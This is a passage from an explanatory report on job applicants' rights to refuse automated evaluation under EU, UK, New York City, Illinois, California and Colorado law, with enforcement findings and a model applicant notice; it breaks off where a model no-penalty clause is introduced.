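There is no good count of how often people invoke Article 22. The reported cases give some idea of what people receive when they do, but these cases come from unusually persistent people.

CK, the Austrian woman who was refused the phone contract, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, but the phone operator had been told the opposite. Another Austrian court had ruled in October 2019 that the company had not given her enough information. The city authority enforcing that ruling then decided that the company had met its obligations, although the company had sent her nothing further.

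The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so providing a complex formula or describing every step in the calculation is not enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A job applicant, for example, could be told that two more years of experience would have raised a rating from fair to good.

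Companies often resist such requests by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did, but they can no longer decide for themselves what to withhold. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* explains that a company that believes the information is secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The court regarded the explanation mainly as a way to help people contest a decision, but it comes too late to help someone decide whether to be scored. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions when collecting their data, and to include meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. This is closer to what an applicant needs to make that choice.

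Delay may be the greater problem, because an employer would fill a job long before the courts settled a dispute over it. OQ complained to her regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won in Austria in 2019 but was still trying to get her explanation when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

### Why consent rarely works for job applicants

Explicit consent is one way to give people a choice about automated evaluation, but under the GDPR it counts only if it is freely given. Consent is not free if the person would suffer some detriment for refusing or withdrawing it. Hoofnagle and colleagues compare the quality of consent the law requires with that required for medical treatment, and they believe the requirements make consent unusable in many settings.

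Employment is one of the hardest settings for consent, because people depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of saying no. Applicants who need the job are in little better a position. European regulators still accept consent at work when refusing has no adverse consequences. In an example from their guidance, a film crew wants to film in part of an office. The employer can ask the people who sit there for their consent, provided that those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere and are not penalized.

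In hiring, the counterpart to the equivalent desk is a human route with equal prospects. If an employer asks 1,000 applicants to consent to a solely automated decision and 60 refuse, it must be able to show that refusing did not hurt them. If nobody opens their files, the other 940 faced the same hidden penalty for refusing, so their consent was probably not free. The employer could then lose its legal basis for every automated decision in that round of hiring.

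Relying on consent also means that the employer must send applicants who do nothing to the human route, which might then receive far more than 60 people. Applicants can withdraw their consent later, so the employer needs a way to move them to the human route after the software has scored them.

The EDPB's guidelines on online platforms offer a useful model. Some platforms let users choose between recommendations with and without profiling. The board wants them to present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards profiling and honour their choice. While the option without profiling is active, the platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile that user. An employer following the same approach would not let software score refusers in the background, where a recruiter might later see the result.

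### The law at the end of 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Its version of Article 22 replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which they are allowed. It also allowed organisations to use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Some in industry welcomed this as a clarification. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticised the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

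Under the current wording of the contract exception, an employer that has people read refusers' applications may weaken its own claim that automation is necessary, because it has shown that people can do the work. This gives employers a perverse reason not to offer an opt-out. An employer can answer that reading 60 applications does not prove it could read 1,000, but the Commission's proposed wording would make that argument unnecessary. It would also remove one of the few legal pressures on employers to consider whether people could do the job.

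Member states have been less keen on the change. In February, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where they negotiate, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council's draft appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), negotiators provisionally agreed on the package's AI provisions on 7 May, and by June the two parts of the package had "diverged sharply". At the start of December 2026, Article 22 still applied in its original form.

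The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records. The UK now allows full automation of most significant decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted if the decision uses sensitive data |
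| What counts as solely automated | No meaningful human involvement, as courts and regulators interpret the article | No meaningful human involvement, as the law itself now states |
| Choice before the decision | Only where the organisation relies on explicit consent | Only where it relies on explicit consent, chiefly for sensitive data |
| Rights after the decision | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

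A British employer can therefore let software reject applicants without their consent and without showing that automation is necessary, if it has another lawful basis for using their data. Those applicants have a right to a review after the decision but no general right to refuse beforehand. The new law also makes profiling relevant to whether human involvement is meaningful, which should make it harder to pass off a quick glance at a score as a human decision.

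In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. The French regulator, CNIL, also announced the choice in *Actualité du CEPD*. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* explains that national regulators will join voluntarily. Some may investigate individual employers, while others may only gather facts. The action will cover both Article 22 and applicants' right of access to information about how they were assessed.

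The regulators have not yet published their questions. Privacy Track, which runs a compliance platform, advises employers to measure how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendation and to check whether reviewers have the data, time and authority to disagree. A high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers approve recommendations without scrutiny, because the software may be right, but the employer should be able to explain the rate.

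### Choosing what an opt-out covers

The most useful part of Article 22 for a designer is its broad idea of a decision, especially after SCHUFA. Coverage depends on whether a score determines what happens to someone, whatever the organisation calls the tool. Privacy Track gives the example of software that hides low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view, which can determine the outcome for them without issuing a rejection.

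The word "solely" is best left out because it makes coverage depend on how carefully a recruiter worked, which applicants cannot see and employers may not know. An opt-out also has to take effect before a recruiter deals with a file, when nobody can be sure how much attention the recruiter will give it. A better rule would cover any software that scores, ranks or labels applicants in a way that affects who gets an interview, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

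The difference is clearest in the middle rows of this table, which applies both tests to the employer with 1,000 applicants.

| What the employer does | Is it a solely automated decision in the EU? | Should the opt-out cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below a cut-off, unread | Yes | Yes |
| Software ranks everyone, and recruiters open only the top 200 files | Probably, for the other 800 | Yes |
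| Recruiters read every file with the score beside it | Probably not, if they really consider each one | Yes |
| A form rejects anyone without the legal right to work | Disputed | No |
| Software finds a time for the interview | No | No |

The status of the right-to-work question is disputed. The ICO does not treat the outcome of such a filter as a decision, but Privacy Track tells employers to include "knockout questions" when they list the steps at which software shapes the result. Either way, it makes sense to exclude these questions from the opt-out, since a human reader would have to apply the same rule. Applicants still need a way to correct mistakes, such as a wrongly ticked box. The exclusion should apply only to fixed requirements the employer can state in advance. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the opt-out by turning a score into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant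 reached 70 points.

A designer should also fill the gap that Article 22 leaves after a refusal by writing opt-out rules that name the human route and require it to give refusers equal prospects. Even with these rules, an employer in the EU still needs one of Article 22's three exceptions if its software rejects the remaining applicants without meaningful human involvement.

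## Writing the notice and the offer: the New York City and Illinois rules

Once an employer has decided which software its opt-out covers, it has to tell applicants what the software does and what will happen if they refuse it. New York City and Illinois laws regulate this notice much more closely than the human alternative to the software, so an employer can comply fully and still ignore everyone who refuses.

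### New York City's right to ask

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year for differences in how it treats people by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of this bias audit. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

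Under the statute, the notice must let candidates request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The research institute Data & Society describes this as a right to request alternative methods in *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, which it submitted while the city was drafting its rules. Readers can easily mistake a right to request an alternative for a right to receive one. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), tells employers that their notices must inform people of a right to "opt out".

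The city's rules give applicants much less. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set them out in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*. Section 5-304 requires an employer's notice to include instructions for requesting an alternative process or an accommodation "under other laws, if available". The rules do not require employers to provide an alternative process, so they may refuse a request for one. The section also does not require them to answer the request or to delay scoring the applicant in the meantime.

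The department's guidance for the public, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), omits the alternative process. Its list of what a notice must contain mentions only instructions for requesting an accommodation. An employer that wrote its notice from the guidance could leave applicants unaware that they might also ask for an alternative process.

The notice period of ten business days does not guarantee applicants time to decide, because it need not depend on when they apply. An employer can post one general notice on the jobs section of its website and start using the tool ten business days later, for any position. If it posts the notice in early January, it can score a June applicant within minutes of their application. That person may never have seen the notice. Employers may instead put the notice in a job posting or send it by post or email. An email sent to each applicant ten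 business days before scoring would give them time to decide, but the employer chooses the method.

New York City's law applies to jobs based at an office in the city, but only city residents are entitled to the notice. If a New Jersey resident applies for a job in Manhattan, the employer does not have to give them the notice but must still have had the tool audited.

### How employers can place themselves outside the law

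Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" people's judgement. The city's rules narrow that phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's score, label or ranking and considers nothing else.
- The employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

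An employer can avoid the weighting test by slightly changing the weights. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants combines a software score with ratings from two recruiters. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and each rating for 30%, but not if all three count equally, even though the software scores the same people in the same way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of an employer that uses AI to analyse candidates' voices and body language but escapes the law by treating the analysis as one of several equally important factors. If the hiring manager pays most attention to the AI, outsiders are unlikely to find out.

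The rules cover only techniques in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative weight. If a manager decides that a degree earns ten points and each year of experience earns two, software that only adds up the points probably falls outside the law, even if it rejects 900 people.

Emily Lamm, a lawyer quoted in the To Vima article, said that some employers consider themselves exempt because people make the final hiring decision. Under the DCWP's guidance, however, the law covers screening at any point in the process. As under Article 22, a tool can fall within the law if employers leave low-scoring files unopened, even if a person chooses whom to hire.

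Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law can therefore cover a tool at one employer but not at another. They would prefer to define coverage by what the software produces, so that the law would apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking. An employer whose opt-out already covers every such score can give its notices the same scope without waiting for the city to change the law.

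### What researchers and auditors found

Wright and colleagues tested whether ordinary applicants could find the information the law requires. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students often searched for the full half hour before giving up, and they clicked through 17 pages on average looking for a notice.

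A missing notice does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use an automated evaluation tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might notify applicants by email. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, so applicants for those jobs no longer need to opt out.

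The low counts are not a reliable estimate for all employers, because the sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students also never submitted an application, so they would have missed any notice that arrived afterwards. But the study shows that a notice on a website is of little use to someone who has to go looking for it.

Students who did find the documents got little help from them. Some supposed notices were just assurances that the company did not use these tools or did not rely on them alone. Only three notices described the types of data involved, and none of the audit reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a perfectly clear audit would have covered only the automated option, because no law requires employers to publish how fairly their human reviewers treat people.

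A later study, the 2025 conference paper *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits but reached a similar conclusion. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, published in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report the paper cites, though not all such software makes predictions about applicants. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

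#### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective in a December 2025 report (2024-N-6). The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

The department chose the 32 companies from lists of companies that had already published bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells such audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. But the selection method suggests that the problem is larger than the 17 cases, because the review left out employers that had posted no audit.

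The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. In its guidance, the department also asks complainants to give the tool's name and type, which someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

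Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer review of bias audits. It declined to look for violations proactively or to research why so few people complain, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that violations were widespread. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Employers that are caught face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

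The City Council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, through *Local Law No. 25* (2026). Neither the study nor the department's promises give applicants a right to an alternative process.

None of this work followed people who asked for an opt-out. The students did not apply for jobs, Gerchick and colleagues analysed published documents, and the potential violations that Timko and Schmidt describe concern bias audits and their publication. Joseph Fuller warned in 2024 that applicants who opt out are unlikely to be looked at. That remains an expert's judgement that nobody has properly tested, and the rules give employers no reason to look at these applicants.

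### Saying no in Illinois

Illinois has a stronger rule for AI analysis of video interviews. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies when an employer asks applicants for Illinois jobs to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. The act's main section, the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, requires that, before the interview, the employer tell applicants that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain their consent. The employer may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented.

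So an applicant in Illinois can prevent the analysis, while one in New York can only ask the employer not to use the tool. Illinois applicants who do not respond are also protected, because the employer needs their consent. But the section does not require the employer to have a person watch the video or to offer another kind of interview. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *New privacy protections introduced in Illinois*, reads the law as allowing employers to drop applicants who refuse.

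An employer that still considers applicants who refuse AI analysis may ask them to record the video for a recruiter. This helps people who object to AI analysis but not those who dislike being recorded. In the hiring experiment by Avery and colleagues, being recorded put off far more people than AI analysis did. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of the law, *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, an employer must delete a video, including any copies it has shared, within 30 days of an applicant's request.

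#### A duty to give notice, without rules for the notice

Illinois also amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in decisions from recruitment to dismissal, effective 1 January 2026. Employers violate the Act if their AI has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, if they use zip codes as a stand-in for such a group, or if they fail to give notice that they are using AI. The amendments do not give anyone a right to refuse the use of AI.

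Illinois's notice duty covers much more software than New York's, but employers have little guidance on how to meet it. Byte Back's *Illinois passes bill to regulate use of artificial intelligence in employment settings* (2024) points out that the text requires notice to "an employee" and does not explicitly mention job applicants. In *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth reads the duty as including applicants because the law covers recruitment and hiring. Leaving applicants out would save an employer only one notice and risk a civil rights claim.

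The Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed detailed rules on 15 May 2026 and withdrew them on 2 June, before the public hearing. The department said it needed "continued collaboration with other state agencies", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). It gave no new date, and the rules were still on hold when Cunningham and Witt (2026) published *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* in August. The duty to give notice remains in force, so employers must decide for themselves when and how to meet it.

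The withdrawn proposal is still useful to anyone writing a notice. It would have applied whenever AI "influences or facilitates" an employment decision, so an employer could not have avoided it by changing how much weight a score carried. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Illinois proposed notice rules for complying with workplace AI anti-discrimination law* (2026), the notice would have named the product, its developer and its vendor, and stated which decision the AI affected, for what purpose and for which types of job. It would also have listed the categories of personal data and given a contact for questions. Employers would have had to write the notice in plain language, translate it into the languages commonly spoken by their workforce and make it accessible to disabled employees. They would also have had to include it in every job posting and give it to employees once a year and within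 30 days of adopting a new system.

Despite that detail, the notice would have had to mention only one kind of request, for a disability accommodation. Connecticut's new law similarly requires employers, from October 2027, to give notices that disclose the tool's trade name, its purpose and the sources of its data. Earlier versions of the bill also required employers to tell people about a right to opt out of the processing of their data, but Cunningham and Witt report that legislators dropped this requirement.

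The table shows what applicants get under each of the New York and Illinois laws if they refuse automated evaluation, apart from any accommodation that disability law requires.

| Law | What the employer must do first | Can software still score someone who says no? | Must a person evaluate them instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Give notice, with instructions for requesting an alternative if there is one | Yes | No |
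| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Give notice, explain the AI and obtain consent | No | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Give notice, in a form the state has yet to specify | Yes | No |

### Rewriting a weak notice

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants and 100 interview places uses software to score CVs. Its first attempt at a notice, on the careers page of its website, resembles many that applicants meet:

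> We may use automated tools, including artificial intelligence, to assist our recruitment team. A human always makes the final decision. New York City residents may request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation, if available, by emailing HR.

The notice fails even New York's modest standard, because it does not list what the tool assesses. It also leaves applicants to guess whether the employer will grant a request and what would follow if it did. A better version would appear inside the application form, just before the button that submits it:

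> **Choose how we review your application**
>
> About 1,000 people apply for this job, and we interview 100. We use Acme Match, software made by Acme Software, to score CVs from 0 to 100. It compares your skills, experience and past job titles with the job description. Recruiters start with the highest scores and may never open an application with a low one.
>
> If you prefer, a recruiter will read your application instead. You do not need to give a reason. If you choose this:
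>
> - The software will not score you.
> - A recruiter will read your whole application and judge it by the same criteria.
> - You will have the same chance of an interview as an equally qualified applicant whom the software scores.
> - You will hear from us by 9 April, like everyone else.
> - Your interviewers will not know which option you chose.
>
> ☐ Use the software  ☐ Have a recruiter read my application
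>
> You can change your mind until applications close on 19 March. We will not score anyone before 22 March.
>
> Whichever option you choose, you can ask Ana Ruiz at the address below if you need a change to any part of the process because of a disability.
>
> You can also read about the data we use and how long we keep it, our latest bias audit, and last year's interview rates for both options.

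**The description of the software.** The new version states that the employer uses the software, because "may use" leaves applicants unsure whether there is anything to refuse. It also replaces "a human always makes the final decision", which can be true and still mislead. Robert Kerans, an IT manager in the To Vima article, agreed to AI vetting when he applied to Accenture and was rejected within 45 minutes. Accenture said that people always have the final say on whether a candidate advances. Kerans needed to know whether anyone would read his application, and a sentence about final decisions would not have told him. The new version also names the product, following the Illinois proposal and the Connecticut law, which gives applicants something to cite if they complain.

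The weak version limits the offer to New York City residents. The new version extends it to everyone, which is simpler to run and avoids treating two applicants for the same job differently because of where they live. The chief executive of HiredScore, which sells AI hiring software, says most of its clients already let applicants outside New York opt out.

The employer knows whether it has a human route, so the phrase "if available" leaves applicants needlessly uncertain. The new version offers them a choice that takes effect at once, so they don't have to email a request and wait for approval. Neither box is ticked in advance, because an applicant who overlooks a pre-ticked box hasn't made a choice. More people will probably choose a recruiter as a result, and the employer has to plan for that.

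**The consequences of refusing.** The box that Jennifer Maravegias ticked listed only what would not happen to her application, so the new version also lists what will happen. Each line in the list is a promise that the employer has to keep. The employer therefore needs enough recruiters to reply by 9 April and a system that hides the choice from interviewers, and it has to test whether the two options give equal chances.

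**Disability.** Like New York's rule, the weak version offers an alternative process and an accommodation in the same sentence, which can confuse readers in the same way as a shared checkbox. The new version separates the two and includes a request for a reason only where the law makes the reason relevant.

The students in the Cornell study struggled to find notices even with training, so the employer puts this one where applicants have to make the choice. If the employer also publishes the text in the job posting on 1 March, applicants have about three weeks before any scoring begins, which satisfies New York City's requirement of ten business days' notice. Because scoring doesn't start until applications close, someone who applies on the first day can still change their mind.

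Research cited by Wright and colleagues suggests that people would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy disclosures they encounter. The form therefore contains only the information applicants need to make a choice, with links to the rest. It gives interview rates for both options because the researchers complain that applicants learn about bias in the software but nothing about the human alternative. Each year's figures should have their own web address so that new results do not replace the old ones.

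Before using the notice, the employer should show it to a few people outside the company and ask them what would happen to their application under each option. If they can't answer, the employer should revise the wording. An employer that also uses AI to analyse recorded interviews for Illinois jobs needs a separate explanation and separate consent for that step.

A reassuring notice can do harm if the employer does not keep its promises. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that statements welcoming diversity can lead minority applicants to reveal information that biased recruiters then use against them. An opt-out notice likewise prompts applicants to reveal that they distrust the employer's software. An employer without a working human route should replace the better version with "We use software to score every application, and we cannot consider yours without it." Applicants would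 still have no real choice, but they would know that before filling out the form.

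## Setting exceptions and banning retaliation: the California and Colorado rules

New York City lets employers ignore a request for an alternative process. California will be stricter from 1 January 2027, when its privacy regulations will require many businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions, to explain how they will decide about anyone who opts out, and not to retaliate. The exceptions are broad, especially in hiring. Colorado's new law, due to take effect the same day, relies on human review after the decision.

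### Who gets an opt-out in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover software that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Software does so if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

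If recruiters at the employer with 1,000 applicants open only the top 200 files, the software has probably decided the other 800 cases, so the regulations would apply to them. The regulations do not apply, and nobody can opt out, if recruiters properly consider every file with the score beside it. The law firm Littler points out that employers can take a tool out of the rules entirely this way. It also warns that the rules may cover simple filters, such as one that rejects applicants who lack a certificate.

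The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed broader rules, which also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision (*Proposed Text of Regulations*, 2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), objected that the draft went beyond the statute. The agency later narrowed the rules to simplify them and reduce costs for businesses, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

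The final rules apply to decisions to provide or deny loans and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Employment includes hiring, promotion, pay, the allocation of work, and dismissal. Public bodies and many non-profits are exempt. So are smaller companies, unless they handle large amounts of personal data or earn most of their revenue from selling it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year.

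### The notice and the request

In California, a business must notify people, including job applicants, before or when it collects the data its software will process. The notice has to name the specific decision, explain how to opt out, and mention the ban on retaliation. It must also describe, through a link if necessary, what data affect the output, how the business uses that output, and what the alternative process is for people who opt out.

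A business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and an online business must provide a form that people can reach through a clearly labelled link in the notice. A business can't require people to create an account or prove their identity to opt out, and it must let them confirm that it has processed their request. It may let people accept some uses and refuse others, such as accepting CV scoring but refusing voice analysis, if it also offers a single option to refuse all of them.

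If someone opts out before processing starts, the business must not use the software to process their data. If they opt out later, the business has up to 15 business days to stop, which could be longer than the hiring round. The rules do not expressly require it to discard a score it already has. After an opt-out, the business must generally wait 12 months before asking that person to consent to the same use. An employer that puts the choice on every application form may therefore have to apply a refusal to the person's next application.

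The regulations set no standard for the human route. A business must describe the route, but no provision requires it to be as quick as the automated one, to have competent staff or to offer an equal chance of success.

### Three exceptions

A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the software's output and consider whatever the person submits to support the appeal. The notice must then explain how to appeal instead of how to opt out. A business can use this exception for any kind of decision.

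The other two exceptions require neither an opt-out nor an appeal. One covers hiring and admissions, if the business uses the software solely to assess a person's ability to perform at work or in an educational programme. The other covers software that a business uses solely to allocate work or set pay. In both cases the software must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.

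| Decision | Can a business offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal? |
|---|---|
| Hiring or admission to a course | Yes, if the software only assesses ability to perform, works and does not unlawfully discriminate |
| Allocating work or setting pay | Yes, if the business uses the software only for that, and it works and does not unlawfully discriminate |
| Promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal | No |
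| Awarding a degree, or suspending or expelling a student | No |
| Loans, housing or healthcare | No |

A typical CV-scoring tool could fall under the hiring exception. The exception does not specify how a business must show that its software works, or who should check. An employer must name the exception in its notice, but applicants have no easy way to test the claim.

The word "solely" limits the exception. The regulations define performance at work as carrying out the duties of the job, excluding a person's interest in seeking other employment. Software that marks applicants down for short jobs because it predicts they will soon leave would probably not qualify for the exception. Jeff Sepeta, who had worked short contracts, could then be entitled to an opt-out or an appeal.

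None of this is likely to change before the compliance date. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) listed the sections on opting out and on access to information among those the agency might amend. However, when the agency, now called CalPrivacy (2026), opened a consultation on 4 December, its announcement did not mention automated decisions. The consultation runs until 20 January 2027 and covers technical revisions and the browser signals people use to tell websites not to sell their data.

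### What the ban on retaliation reaches

Section 1798.125 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.125*, bars businesses from giving people a different level or quality of service, or retaliating against employees, job applicants and contractors, for using their privacy rights. California's regulations apply this ban to people who opt out of automated decisions, but they do not define retaliation.

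The ban protects only people who have exercised a legal right. If an employer relies on the hiring exception, its applicants have no right to opt out, and under the regulations an employer does not discriminate by refusing a request on permitted grounds. An employer that voluntarily offers an opt-out when an exception applies could probably penalize people for using it without breaching this ban. The three cases below assume that the applicant has the right to opt out.

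An employer that emails an applicant "we do not consider applicants who opt out" clearly breaches the ban on retaliation. The applicant can prove it with that email, or with a rejection code that gives the opt-out as the reason.

Human review is bound to differ from automated evaluation, so the ban on retaliation can't prohibit every difference. If human review takes longer only because of the time needed to read each file, the employer can argue that the delay isn't retaliation. That argument is much weaker if recruiters leave the refusers' files until the interview places have gone. To tell ordinary delay from retaliation, a refuser would need to know when each file arrived, when someone opened it and when the places filled up. Outside employment, a business may also offer a lower level of service if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the person's data.

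When someone opts out and the resulting blank score lowers their ranking, the employer may not have meant to punish anyone. It can argue that its system puts every blank at the bottom, including those caused by technical faults, so it treated nobody differently *because* they opted out. The person who opted out can reply that doing so caused the blank. Courts have not yet chosen between these readings because the duty has not taken effect.

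A person who opts out has a better argument that does not depend on the employer's motive. If the system stores the blank as zero and ranks the file, and no one reads it, the software has still decided the case and the employer has not honoured the opt-out. If the employer's notice said a person would read the file, the employer has also broken that promise.

#### Proving a breach

Someone who refuses automated evaluation can ask the business how it used the software in their case. The answer must cover the software's output, the outcome and how the output affected the outcome, so it should reveal any zero stored as their score. But the business may reply that it used no software on this person, and it can withhold trade secrets. It also doesn't have to disclose how other applicants fared.

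That comparison matters most for the slower queue and the blank score. If only 10% of applicants are selected, one refuser's rejection doesn't show that refusers are penalized. If all 60 refusers are rejected, the chance of that happening on equal terms is below one in 500, but none of them can see the pattern. Companies that handle the data of ten million or more people a year must publish how many opt-out requests they received, granted and denied, but not what happened to the people who made them. A regulator investigating a complaint could more easily get those figures.

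The record-keeping rules also help. A business must keep its records of requests for at least 24 months, and may use them only to meet its legal duties and to review and improve its compliance. An employer may therefore use the opt-out log to check whether people who refuse fare worse, but a recruiter who consults it when choosing interviewees breaks the rule, whatever the motive.

### Colorado's law at the end of 2026

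Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November.

Enforcement may start later. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and a court order suspending enforcement also covers its replacement. LawFuel reports that the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company must file within 28 days of the final rules. Counting from 19 November, the deadline to file is 17 December. A delay in enforcement does not remove employers' duties, so they should still prepare for January.

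Colorado's law covers many more tools than California's. It applies to software that helps to make, guide or assist a decision and has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes a rule that presumes such influence when software scores or ranks a person and the employer reviews the result before or while deciding. To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. The recruiters who read every file with the score beside it would take their employer outside California's rules, but Colorado's law would apply unless the employer rebutted the presumption. Colorado's law also has no exemption for small employers or non-profits.

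Employers must notify people before using the software, though a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse decision, people can get a plain-language explanation that includes the software's role, and they can correct factual errors in their data. They cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* also lists meaningful human review and a duty to keep records for three years. Sepeta would need the human review, because his employment dates would be accurate and correction would not help him.

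The law does not add a right to refuse the software in advance. An employer could reject an applicant for asking to avoid it, and that applicant might not get a review, because the software never scored them and so did not influence the decision.

### Opt-out before, or appeal after

Both states let a business satisfy the law with an appeal, and businesses have good reasons to prefer one. Every applicant is scored on the same scale, so no scores are missing. The employer doesn't have to staff an alternative evaluation before it knows how many people will use it. An appeal also tends to include a specific complaint, which gives the reviewer somewhere to start.

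The saving depends on how few people appeal. If 60 applicants opt out, reviewers have to read 60 files. If everyone is scored and 900 are rejected, reviewers read fewer than 60 files only if under one in 15 rejected applicants appeals, and each appeal may take longer because it brings new information. Businesses do not consider human review cheap. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) described human review as among the obligations with the highest impact. He asked Colorado to estimate the cost of its rules and to give businesses at least 12 months to comply.

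An appeal also lets applicants send the reviewer facts that were missing from the application, but they need to know what to dispute. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. An opt-out doesn't require this investigation and, unlike an appeal, helps people who object to being scored at all.

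### A model no-penalty clause

An employer could put the clause below in its hiring policy and in its contract with the software vendor. The clause applies even where an exception would excuse the employer from offering an opt-out.

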